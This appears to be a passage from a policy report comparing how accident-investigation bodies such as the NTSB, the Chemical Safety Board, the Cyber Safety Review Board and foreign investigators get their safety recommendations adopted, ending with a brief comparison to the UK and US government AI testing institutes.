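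In nine of the 19 cases without action, the authority replied that the request fell outside its role or legal mandate. In the other ten, it considered the change irrelevant or unnecessary, for example because existing rules already covered the problem. In Leveson's terms, the first group lacked the power to act and the second disagreed with the investigators' picture of the system. Better evidence might have persuaded some authorities in the second group, but it could not have given the first group the power to act. Six months is early to judge results, and Cedergren did not assess whether the completed actions worked.

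### Trust in the analysis

Some of the Swedish refusals reflected doubts about the investigation. In one incident, railway carriages rolled away because staff who did not know the site well had not secured them. The board recommended that the safety authority ensure that operators' safety systems checked staff competence. But its report contained little about how the authority's own supervision had contributed to the incident. Authority staff told Cedergren that they could not carry out a recommendation that the facts and analysis did not fully support.

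A sound analysis isn't always enough to make recipients act either. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues interviewed 25 Swedish investigators from seven fields for *Strategies for dealing with resistance to recommendations from accident investigations*, which describes ways to overcome resistance that arises from ethical objections and questions of power.

Recipients also disagree about what a credible recommendation should contain. The Swedish transport authorities wanted recommendations to describe the intended effect and leave the solution to the recipient, according to Trafa's *The transport authorities handling of recommendations by the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority* (2014). Some authorities valued the investigations more than the recommendations.

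In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) studied the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England and cannot enforce its recommendations. They held focus groups with 12 of its investigators and interviewed 11 senior people at national health organizations that receive its advice. Recipients complained that recommendations came without estimates of the problem's size or the cost of fixing it. Investigators thought that recipients did not understand risk.

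Investigators can satisfy these preferences by leaving the design of a remedy to the recipient while showing that the problem is worth paying to fix. The NTSB often leaves recipients less choice than the Swedish authorities would like, since it may name the exact equipment it wants. Unlike the FAA, it does not have to show that a fix is worth the cost.

### Carpenter's theory of reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed a theory of how agencies gain influence beyond their legal powers. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2011) define an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by multiple audiences. The NTSB's audiences include Congress, the FAA, airlines, pilots, reporters and victims' families. Carpenter also distinguishes reputations for results, technical skill, moral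 conduct and proper procedure. An agency's reputation can differ across these areas, so people may trust the NTSB's metallurgists and still find the agency slow.

The US Post Office in the early twentieth century, one of Carpenter's main cases, built support across party lines, which made it hard for politicians to stop programs they had not asked for. But the Post Office could run its programs itself, while the NTSB needs others to carry out its recommendations. Carpenter's theory is therefore better at explaining why Congress protects the NTSB and draws on its recommendations than why an airline or a regulator would pay to carry one out.

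*Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) raises two objections to relying on reputation. Audiences may credit an agency with expertise it doesn't have, and politicians may hesitate to supervise an agency that many people admire. The second danger is smaller for an agency that can only recommend, because a regulator or legislature still makes the decision.

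Congress has criticized the NTSB despite admiring it. At a 1999 hearing published in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2002), Senator John McCain praised the agency's work but attacked its members' travel, only 15% of which had been related to accidents over the previous five years. But a senator can check travel records much more easily than a finding about metal fatigue, so Bertelli and Busuioc's first objection still applies.

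### Refusing in public

The NTSB starts publicizing an investigation at the accident scene, where it briefs reporters and streams some of the briefings live. Its hearings and public docket let anyone compare a manufacturer's explanation with the NTSB's, and its online database shows how federal recipients replied to its recommendations.

These tools reach many people. In 2025 the NTSB counted more than 685,000 media mentions, 34 million views of its posts on X and 1.6 million page views on its website. It produced more than 60 videos and live streams. Less publicly, it held about 60 meetings with recipients and followed up with 138 emails and calls.

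None of those figures measures adoption. In 2025, the NTSB's acceptable closures fell well below their recent average, even though the Potomac collision brought the agency heavy coverage. Many recommendations that close in a given year date from earlier years, so the drop doesn't show that publicity failed.

Peerally and colleagues offer more direct but discouraging evidence. HSSIB's investigators treated publishing recipients' replies as a substitute for authority. But the recipients answered to regulators and superiors who could take enforcement action or lower their performance ratings, and a published reply mattered little by comparison. Investigators had doubts too. One said a reply could sound positive while making it obvious that the organization would do nothing.

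The sample was small, and most of the recipients were public or professional bodies with no customers to lose. Companies may be more sensitive to publicity. Didion Milling began cooperating with the CSB in the same month the board publicly criticized the company for ignoring its recommendations. The timing is good evidence that the criticism mattered, although it is only one case and other pressures may have contributed.

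Regulators have resisted recommendations for much longer. The CSB's public criticism of OSHA did not produce a dust rule, and the NTSB's published objections did not persuade the FAA to require ADS-B In. OSHA and the FAA had reasons that people in government could defend, such as cost or competing priorities. A regulator risks little by refusing publicly if Congress and the White House accept its reasons.

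### The Most Wanted List

The NTSB created its best-known publicity tool, the Most Wanted List of safety improvements, in 1990 and used it to focus its campaigns. In 2003, after a meeting to update the list, the NTSB ordered a 30-day review of whether its advocacy programs were effective.

The list for 2019 and 2020 covered 267 open recommendations. The NTSB picked out 46 of these, the "Focused 46", that it believed recipients could and should carry out within two years. According to the NTSB (2019), eight of the 267 closed in the first five months. Recipients had carried out six, using an alternative method for one and doing more than requested for another. The NTSB closed the seventh as unacceptable and replaced the eighth, the only one it identified as part of the Focused 46, with a newer recommendation.

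The next list had a similar start. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that after about a year, eight recommendations on the 2021–2022 list had closed and 167 remained open. None of the eight concerned aviation.

The six successes in 2019 amount to about 2% of the list in five months, and the eight closures on the later list to less than 5% in a year. These low rates don't show that the list was useless, since the NTSB probably chose many items because recipients were resisting them. A fair test would compare the listed recommendations with unlisted ones of similar age, cost and recipient, drawn from the average of about 1,200 that the NTSB had open at the time.

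When the NTSB (2023) announced that it was retiring its Most Wanted List, it credited the list's campaigns with helping to bring about positive train control, fuel-tank inerting, child booster-seat laws and rules against drunk boating. The list wasn't the only cause of the first two, since positive train control became law only after the Chatsworth crash and inerting needed a cheaper design. It may have helped more with seat-belt and boating laws, because the NTSB can use a national campaign to make the same argument to many state legislatures.

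Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, described the list as a tool that had worked well "especially in the days before social media". The NTSB announced no replacement and now campaigns on individual recommendations and on new safety problems as they arise. This is more flexible, but the public can no longer check how a fixed set of priorities fared over two years.

### The CSB's videos

The CSB is best known to the public for its animated videos. A narrator describes an accident step by step while the animation shows, for example, how a tank overflowed and where the vapor ignited. Investigators then explain the causes and the recommendations. The CSB's YouTube channel has hundreds of thousands of subscribers.

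A CSB video can influence people who will never receive a recommendation. An engineer who recognizes the equipment in an animation might plausibly check the same valve at another plant, but the number of viewers doesn't show how many of them changed anything. The videos also haven't overcome determined resistance. The CSB released one on combustible dust in 2009, and OSHA still abandoned its dust rule in 2017.

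### Families, reporters and politicians

Political attention had a much stronger effect than published replies in the English study. One organization had a system for tracking recommendations but used it only for "very high-profile" ones. Investigators told Peerally and colleagues that inquiries into maternity care had become so politically important that they displaced other work. One interviewee said that recommendations that didn't fit a recipient's existing plans could end up "in the bin".

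The history of ADS-B In fits this finding. The FAA could refuse the NTSB for years, but Congress found it harder to ignore the families of the 67 people who died. In both cases the pressure came from people the recipient already had to satisfy, such as ministers or voters.

Attention tends to follow dramatic deaths more closely than risk, which weakens this mechanism. At the 1999 hearing, Senator Ernest Hollings pointed out that the NTSB spent most of its resources on aviation, which its own data showed to be the safest way to travel. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that an NTSB manual for regional investigators lists likely media coverage and whether a celebrity was on board among the factors in deciding how to respond to a crash.

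NTSB officials replied that they give priority to accidents likely to produce recommendations for a whole industry. The agency had fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. Congress also requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident but only significant events in other kinds of transport, which partly explains the imbalance. If attention helps to get recommendations adopted, investigating famous crashes may be a sensible use of investigators' time, but hazards that kill a few people at a time, such as combustible dust, still get less attention.

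### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

If a company ignores a published warning and then has the accident it described, it can expect victims to argue that it knew about the danger. That prospect could push companies to act, though legal limits on using accident reports weaken the pressure. The sums at stake can be very large. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reports an estimate that the EgyptAir crash that year could cost the companies involved up to $600 million.

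One recipient in the English study, who felt overwhelmed by recommendations, described each new one as "another thing you're liable for". So recipients do notice the legal risk, but the comment doesn't show that fear of liability led to any change. That fear might equally lead an organization to write careful replies that admit nothing.

Present evidence gives weaker support to insurance and lost business as reasons recipients act. An insurer could raise a refinery's premium after reading a CSB report, and an airline could avoid an aircraft with an unresolved defect. Researchers could test for these effects by comparing premiums, orders or share prices before and after a report. Insurers seem more likely to respond than passengers, since few passengers read accident reports.

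### Cooperation without blame

Investigators also depend on companies for information. Investigations that assign no legal liability rest on the theory that people will admit mistakes and share data more freely if the investigator isn't building a case against them. This should improve the findings, and a company that helped establish the facts may find it harder to reject the recommendations.

The NTSB's own cases support both sides. While the agency was investigating rudder problems on the Boeing 737, Boeing found in its own tests that the rudder could jam, and told the NTSB. The redesign and refit cost well over $100 million. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chair, cited this as an example of how well the party system worked.

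But Boeing behaved differently in the TWA Flight 800 investigation. It told the NTSB that it had no studies on whether air-conditioning equipment near the center fuel tank could heat the fuel and create flammable vapor, although it had one about 747s. According to Salon, it took three years, a Senate subcommittee chair, Congress's audit office and a freedom-of-information request to get the study released. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions. Even if that is true, the investigators lacked evidence they needed.

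The former congressman Norman Mineta, who had overseen the NTSB, defended the party system by arguing that the parties' interests cancel out. A pilots' union will challenge a manufacturer that blames the crew, and an airline will challenge a union that blames maintenance. This check works only if another party knows about the evidence and has a reason to disclose it. The check failed when Boeing and United Airlines found a 737 with rudder problems during routine maintenance and did not tell the NTSB until they had a chance to run tests.

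Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, told Salon that party members caused delays or made misleading statements "all the time". This is one person's recollection, and it does not establish how often such conduct changed a finding.

### RAND's review of the NTSB

NTSB Chairman Jim Hall commissioned the research organization RAND to review the party system after a series of difficult investigations. His reasons, given in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, included the complexity of crashes such as TWA 800 and pressure from an "increasingly aggressive" press. RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances but warned that conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or the public's confidence in it. It also found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened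 the NTSB's ability to lead investigations.

Lebow had told Congress in May 1999 that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, compared with an industry average of 42, and that 40% of the most experienced employees said they received no training. These shortages make the conflicts of interest more dangerous. Kahl (2001), in *The Book Shelf*, a review for a group representing air-crash victims and their families, emphasizes that investigators have to know which questions to ask and whether the answers are right. That will be harder for an exhausted investigator with outdated training when the only expert available works for the manufacturer.

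The RAND team wanted to keep the party system and give the NTSB more independent help from NASA, the Air Force and universities. Its report called the agency "insular" for not using such expertise, according to Flight International. Hall blamed the White House budget office for ignoring repeated requests for more investigators. Both criticisms could be right, since outside experts would have been useful whatever the size of the staff.

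Victims' lawyers wanted their own experts to take part in investigations. Lebow opposed this because lawyers would rush to sign up clients and because families lack technical knowledge of aircraft. The second reason is weak, since the lawyers were proposing to send experts. RAND suggested letting claimants ask the NTSB to reconsider a case if a lawsuit uncovered new evidence. The agency could then learn about documents that a party had withheld, without including claimants in the investigation.

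After the review, the Congressional Research Service (2006) noted continuing concern about companies lobbying NTSB officials over the wording of findings and about the agency's heavy reliance on experts whose employers had an interest in the result.

### The costs of independence

Independence helps an investigator criticize powerful organizations, but it can leave the investigator poorly informed about them. Swedish railway interviewees told Cedergren that investigators need industry experience to understand an accident, but that this experience can give them tunnel vision. An outside investigator may see more clearly but recommend something the regulator has no legal power to do.

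HSSIB tries to solve this by consulting recipients before it publishes. Recipients complained that the consultation came too late, while investigators said they had sometimes softened recommendations after hearing they were unachievable. Peerally and colleagues classified 39 recommendations from HSSIB's predecessor. They rated 36 as the weakest type, such as new policies or training, and none as the strongest, such as removing a hazard by design. Consultation probably isn't the only cause, because local hospital investigations show the same pattern.

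Errors and delays can also damage an investigator's reputation. The Swedish safety authority's complaints about unsupported recommendations show that an error can give a recipient a reason to refuse. The evidence on delay comes mainly from politicians. In February 1999 the cargo ship *New Carissa* ran aground in Oregon and leaked fuel oil. More than five months later the Coast Guard still hadn't explained why, and Senator Ron Wyden told a Senate hearing that he was interested in giving the NTSB a larger role in maritime accidents. At the same hearing, Hollings pressed the NTSB about its own unfinished report on the *Morning Dew* accident in South Carolina, but said he generally supported the agency's needs.

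## What changes when powers, funding or members differ

Comparing countries gives some idea of how much a duty to answer recommendations matters. Australian law gives any recipient of a transport safety recommendation, including a private company, 90 days to answer it, and ignoring the deadline is an offense. US law sets a deadline for only a few federal officials. American cases help show the effects of other differences. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute, and both the NTSB and the CSB have recently lost members.

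### Duties to respond abroad

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada has investigated air, rail, marine and pipeline accidents since 1990. Like the NTSB, it is independent of the regulator and cannot make rules. A federal minister who receives one of its recommendations has 90 days to describe what the government has done or will do, or to explain in writing why it will act differently or not at all. US law places nearly the same duty on the Secretary of Transportation.

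The European Union goes further in aviation. Its Regulation 996/2010 gives every recipient of a safety recommendation 90 days to reply, whether it is a regulator, an airline or a manufacturer. The investigators then have 60 days to tell the recipient whether the reply is adequate, and must give reasons if they disagree with a decision to do nothing. By comparison, the NTSB took more than three months to grade the FAA's replies on the Potomac collision.

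Didion Milling at first ignored all nine of the CSB's recommendations. A duty like Australia's or the EU's, applied to chemical plants, would have required the company to reply in writing, but it could still have refused to adopt them.

Britain relies more on its regulator. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch grew out of the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people, and began work in 2005. It addresses most recommendations to the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. The regulator passes each one to the company that would need to act, assesses the company's response, and normally reports back to the branch within 12 months. Sweden's railway investigators use a similar arrangement.

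This arrangement helps because the official who asks a train company about a recommendation works for an agency that can also take enforcement action against the company. But the regulator may have to judge the response to a finding about its own supervision. The British investigators partly address this problem by publishing their concerns when they think a response falls short.

| Investigator | Who must answer | Deadline | Who judges the response |
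|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | NTSB |
| CSB | Heads of the EPA and the Labor Department | 180 days | CSB |
| Transportation Safety Board of Canada | Federal ministers | 90 days | The Canadian board |
| EU aviation investigators | Every recipient | 90 days | The investigators, within 60 days |
| Australian Transport Safety Bureau | Every recipient | 90 days | The Australian bureau |
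| Rail Accident Investigation Branch | Mainly the rail regulator | Normally 12 months | The regulator, with published comments from the investigators |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Nobody | None | Nobody |

### Canada's adoption rate

By the early 2020s the Canadian board had issued a little over 600 recommendations and had given more than 80% of them its top grade, "Fully Satisfactory". That rate covers every recommendation issued, so it is not comparable with the NTSB's 82%, which covers only closed ones. Canada's rate is higher than the closest American equivalents, which are the CSB's 66% in January 2017 and the rough 68% for the NTSB, a figure that mixes two ways of counting.

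The Canadian and American duties to respond are so similar that they can't explain much of the difference. A more likely reason is that Canada issues far fewer recommendations, around 20 a year compared with 131 from the NTSB in 2025. The Canadian board reserves them for serious, widespread problems and handles smaller ones with advisory letters. Because it issues so few, recent recommendations that nobody has had time to carry out also make up a small part of its total. Canada's system of government may also help, because the transport minister usually belongs to the party that controls the House of Commons and can expect to get any law needed for an accepted recommendation passed.

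Canada's higher overall adoption rate doesn't mean it gets expensive safety changes sooner than the US. In 2000, its board asked for additional protection against missed railway signals, and in 2013 it asked for automatic train controls after a passenger train derailed in Burlington, Ontario, killing three crew members. Canada had still not required them when American railroads finished installing positive train control. The US moved first because Congress acted after the Chatsworth crash, and that decision had nothing to do with the NTSB's overall adoption rate.

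British and Swedish rates are harder to compare with American ones because the regulator does the grading. The low completion rate in Cedergren's Swedish study also comes from reports made after about six months, when most American recommendations would be incomplete too.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

People have proposed an NTSB for computer security since 1991, when the National Research Council called for a national collection of data on security incidents. The Belfer Center's *Workshop Organization and Format*, which introduces the findings of a 2021 Harvard workshop with more than 70 experts, lists over a dozen later proposals. By 2016, two supporters of the idea, Steven Bellovin and Adam Shostack, were suggesting investigating why nobody had acted on it.

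Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used it to enter federal agencies. In response, President Biden signed an executive order in May 2021 creating the Cyber Safety Review Board inside the Department of Homeland Security.

The board differed from the NTSB in almost every important respect. It had no subpoena power, so companies could decide whether to talk to it. Its members, initially 15, worked part-time. Some were federal officials, including representatives of the FBI and the National Security Agency, and others came from companies such as Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, a senior Homeland Security official, chaired it. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

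The Cyber Safety Review Board's industry members had current knowledge that a small agency would struggle to find in the people it could hire. They also worked for competitors, suppliers or customers of the companies under review. The NTSB lets a manufacturer's engineers help gather facts but keeps them out of the analysis. The cyber board's industry members wrote the findings, so the board had to rely on members to withdraw from cases in which they had an interest.

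The arrangement's weakness showed early. Biden's order made SolarWinds the subject of the first review, but the board never published a review of it. The board began instead with a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge range of software, then studied a loose group of young hackers called Lapsus$. Both reports gave the whole industry sensible advice, but neither held a powerful company accountable for its decisions.

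### The Microsoft report

The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review examined a mid-2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The hackers forged logins with a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a login is genuine. The State Department discovered the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

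The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the attack was "preventable and should never have occurred". The attackers used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after a replacement caused a large outage, and did not set up an automatic system or an alert for old keys. The board described Microsoft's security culture as inadequate and made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

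Microsoft cooperated, so the board's lack of subpoena power did little visible harm in this case. The board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It admitted to the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Neither Microsoft nor the board established how the key was stolen.

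Microsoft's response was unusually broad. In May 2024 it tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals, and chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to put security ahead of other priorities when they conflicted. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the report identified. He said 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to the company. By September, Microsoft reported that it had moved its signing keys into dedicated secure hardware, automated their replacement and deleted 730,000 unused applications.

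Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Microsoft had announced its main security program in November 2023, five months before the report, although the board's review was already under way. The federal government is also one of Microsoft's largest customers, and hackers had stolen its officials' email. Few recipients of NTSB or CSB recommendations face similar pressure from a customer. But the change in executive pay came a month after the report blamed the company's leadership and culture, so the two seem related.

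In January 2025, in the first days of the second Trump administration, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board's members were still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies, and no report followed. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could remove its members without asking Congress.

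### Accidents and attacks

Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chair, doubted from the beginning that the model would transfer to cybersecurity. At a security conference in August 2021, according to SC Magazine, he pointed out that almost all the accidents the NTSB investigates come from inadvertent error, while cyberattacks are intentional. Cyber investigators therefore face an adversary who is trying to cause the next incident, whereas everyone in an aviation investigation wants to prevent another crash.

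Hart's more specific concern was secrecy. The NTSB publishes its evidence so that people will trust its findings, but prosecutors usually want to keep theirs private until trial. Hart knew of no agency that had to do both.

The Belfer Center notes that the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI when a crash looks like a crime. A cyber board could likewise leave the hackers to the police. In the Microsoft review, the board did not have to catch anyone to find out why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Decisions about replacing keys are ordinary engineering and management, much like decisions about maintaining an aircraft. Some security failures involve no crime, as when a company leaves customers' records on an open server by mistake.

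This answer addresses the causes but not who reads the reports. Hackers can study a report on a breach and adapt, a problem that doesn't arise when the cause is a cracked metal part. Some experts at the Harvard workshop raised this objection, while others argued that secrecy helps attackers more because they can use the same method on one victim after another. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much detail a report includes and when it is published. Explaining that Microsoft should have replaced an old key is of little use to attackers once the key no longer works, but publishing an unfixed flaw would be reckless.

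Scott Shackelford, a cybersecurity scholar who appeared with Hart, accepted that criminal cases limit what a board can publish, and added that a company can hide a cyberattack much more easily than an airline can hide a crash. But he thought a cyber board could draw on existing international standards and cooperation, as the NTSB has benefited from similar bodies abroad. This responds more to doubts about the whole project than to Hart's point about intent.

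A board also needs rules for choosing cases. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident, but nobody could investigate every cyberattack. The R Street Institute's *The next step in federal cybersecurity?* summarizes a 2018 proposal by Paul Rosenzweig, who wanted a threshold for deciding which attacks deserve a review. The cyber board's failure to study SolarWinds suggests that the threshold should be hard to ignore.

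Senior technology executives and experts at the workshop raised a different objection, saying the industry already knows why major incidents happen and how to prevent them. Another participant asked why, then, there were so many security standards. An expert witness in one lawsuit said a published, peer-reviewed account of the breach was wrong and the true facts remained private. Companies that clean up after attacks often work under the threat of litigation and look for the cheapest fix, so they have little reason to publish a full explanation.

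Both sides may be right about different incidents. When companies know the remedy but don't pay for it, another investigation adds little information, though it can embarrass them into acting. Microsoft, for example, knew that it should replace old keys.

### Attempts to close the CSB

Unlike the cyber board, the Chemical Safety Board is established by statute, and it has survived much more hostility. The White House has proposed abolishing it in all six Trump budgets, most recently for fiscal 2027. In January 2026 Congress gave it $14 million for fiscal 2026, by votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). It had received $14.4 million the year before.

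The Trump administration gives two arguments for eliminating the CSB. A budget office spokesperson said that the CSB is "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the president's control of the executive branch, and that it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*).

The constitutional argument would apply to any agency with similar independence, whatever its results. The argument about duplication is weaker. The EPA and OSHA can investigate whether a plant broke their rules, but they have little incentive to report that the rules are inadequate. For example, OSHA was unlikely to publicize the gaps in its own coverage of reactive chemicals that the CSB found. Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog* describes how some people in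 the industry the CSB investigates also objected to the closure plan.

On May 26, 2026, a tank holding up to 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid burst at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The CSB sent a team while the White House was again asking Congress to end the agency's funding on September 30. The CSB was also investigating an October 2025 explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems, a Tennessee explosives plant, which killed 16 workers, more than any other accident in the agency's history.

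By late August the Longview investigators had found that the tank had been judged unfit for service before it failed, according to PBS News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). They had not yet determined the cause. CSB investigations usually take six to 18 months, so this one was likely to run past the end of the fiscal year.

The House's bill for fiscal 2027 would give the CSB $8 million, $6 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. The House proposed $8.2 million for 2026, but the final figure was close to the Senate's, and that could plausibly happen again. A 43% cut would be severe for an agency with about 50 employees, because it spends most of its budget on staff.

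Although the CSB is formally independent, it has not been able to argue openly for its own survival. Its fiscal 2025 budget request argued in detail that preventing one disaster would pay for the agency. But its *Budget Request FY 2027* briefly describes its work and then reports that the president proposes $0 for the agency.

### Two members out of five

Congress can fund the CSB, but only the president can nominate its members. The board has five seats, which have not all been filled since 2011, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). It has had only two members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, since Catherine Sandoval left in July 2025.

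The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (May 6, 2026) explains that the CSB's rules normally require three members for a vote, but if fewer than three are in office, those members are enough if all of them take part. Two members can therefore run the agency as long as they agree, but a tied vote means no action. A single member could approve the budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation.

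That could happen soon. The inspector general expects Johnson's five-year term to end first, and Johnson took office on February 3, 2022. Owens joined the board the same day, and Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* (2026) reports that both terms end in February 2027. But according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Chairperson Steve Owens*, Owens began a separate five-year term as chair in January 2023, which would run until January 2028. Either way, unless the Senate confirms someone or Johnson stays on, the CSB will lose the ability to issue recommendations in February 2027, even if its investigators still have money, evidence and finished drafts.

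The CSB was similarly short of members from May 2020, when Katherine Lemos became its only member, until Owens and Johnson arrived almost two years later. When Biden took office in January 2021, the agency had 14 unfinished investigations, which Oil & Gas Watch blames on the first Trump administration leaving leadership posts empty. The board still published some reports while Lemos was alone, so it seems to have read its rules less strictly then than the inspector general does now.

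The backlog had causes besides vacancies. In September 2022 the inspector general found that poor leadership, too few staff and unclear investigation procedures had interfered with the CSB's mission, according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. Lemos had resigned that July, which left two members until Sandoval joined in February 2023. The agency had cleared its backlog by early 2024, when it still had only three members, so it did not need a full board to recover.

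The inspector general also warned in 2026 about the CSB's information security. The agency had written policies but did not apply them consistently, and its chief information officer's post had been empty since June 2025. An agency that asks companies for confidential plant data needs them to trust that it can protect that data.

### Removals at the NTSB

The NTSB has had more trouble with its membership than with its funding. In May 2025 the White House removed Alvin Brown, a Democrat, from the board, and in March 2026 it removed Todd Inman, a Republican. Federal law allows the president to remove an NTSB member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the White House gave no public reason when it removed Brown.

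John DeLeeuw, a former American Airlines safety executive, joined in March 2026. Michael Graham, the vice chairman, then announced that he would retire on October 2, less than five months after the Senate confirmed him to a new term. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported that his departure would leave three members, Homendy, Tom Chapman and DeLeeuw, unless another arrived first.

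By law, the NTSB needs at least three members to exercise its powers. The CSB's minimum falls with the number of members, which has allowed it to work with two for more than a year. The NTSB's stricter rule prevents one or two people from deciding the cause of a major accident, but it also means that a president could stop the board from voting by removing one more member and nominating no one.

There is little sign so far that the turnover has reduced the NTSB's output. In 2025, the year of Brown's removal, it adopted 18% more investigation reports than in 2024. Its members voted on only 18 of them, so the total mostly reflects the work of its staff. Any harm would be more likely to appear in the few large cases that the members decide. In January 2026, eight months after the White House removed Brown, the members blamed the FAA for the Potomac collision. That suggests they weren't intimidated,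 though the report wouldn't show whether they had left out other criticism.

### Accidents nobody investigates

The NTSB must give Congress a yearly list of accidents that it was legally required to investigate but did not. In 2025 it investigated 24 railroad accidents and did not investigate another 521. It cited limited resources as the reason for 513 of these, which included 387 freight accidents and 80 passenger accidents with damage above the reporting limit, and 46 transit accidents. It gave the same reason for not investigating 21 pipeline accidents. The list contained no aviation, highway or marine accidents.

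The NTSB never opened investigations into these accidents, although the annual report lists them as "not completed". Most were derailments in which nobody died, and the agency judged them less serious than the cases it already had. Six were fatal railroad accidents. The NTSB said that nobody had notified it of five of these, and that it expected little safety benefit from investigating the sixth.

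The pipeline cases are more worrying. They include a fatal natural gas explosion at a home in Clarksburg, West Virginia, another at a duplex in Martins Ferry, Ohio, and a ruptured pipe in Kansas that released about 3,900 barrels of propane. A regulator or the pipeline's owner may have investigated these, but neither has the independence that Congress wanted the NTSB to have.

Congress has dealt with part of the problem by reducing the NTSB's duties. Since 2024, the agency no longer has to investigate railroad accidents at grade crossings or those involving trespassers. This makes sense for trespassing, where another investigation would rarely reveal anything new. But to comply fully in 2025, the NTSB would still have needed to investigate more than 20 times as many railroad accidents as it did, and no plausible budget increase would cover that many.

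More investigators would let the NTSB look for patterns among the derailments it now skips. We don't know how many useful recommendations would result. Adoption rates can't help us estimate the number, because accidents that nobody investigates produce no recommendations.

### Separating the causes

These bodies differ in so many ways that comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Canada's board must persuade a different kind of government, and it issues fewer and more selective recommendations. The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked subpoena power, full-time members and a statute, and its reputation for influence rests mostly on Microsoft's choice to cooperate. If Microsoft had refused, people might now cite the board as proof that subpoenas are essential.

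Following one agency over time removes some but not all of these differences. Between 2021 and 2024 the CSB gained members and its productivity recovered, but it also got a new chair and a larger budget. Any of these changes could have helped. The earlier vacancies may have mattered mainly because they left a poor manager without colleagues.

A change in the law would make a better test if it changed only one thing. Australia came close in 2009, when it began requiring recipients of recommendations to respond within 90 days. But the same reform turned the Australian Transport Safety Bureau from part of a government department into an independent agency, so either change could have explained an improvement afterwards.

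## Government AI institutes compared with the two agencies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart have weaker legal powers than the NTSB and the CSB. Neither institute can subpoena documents, and no law requires anyone to respond to their findings. They mostly test AI models for possible harm before an accident happens, whereas the two agencies investigate accidents afterward.

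### Two institutes inside government departments

AISI is a research organization within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

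The American body has changed its name twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute when it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", as Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. NIST's official page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

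CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The NTSB has no comparable duty to defend American aircraft makers from foreign regulators.

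In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science director and the national cyber director, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

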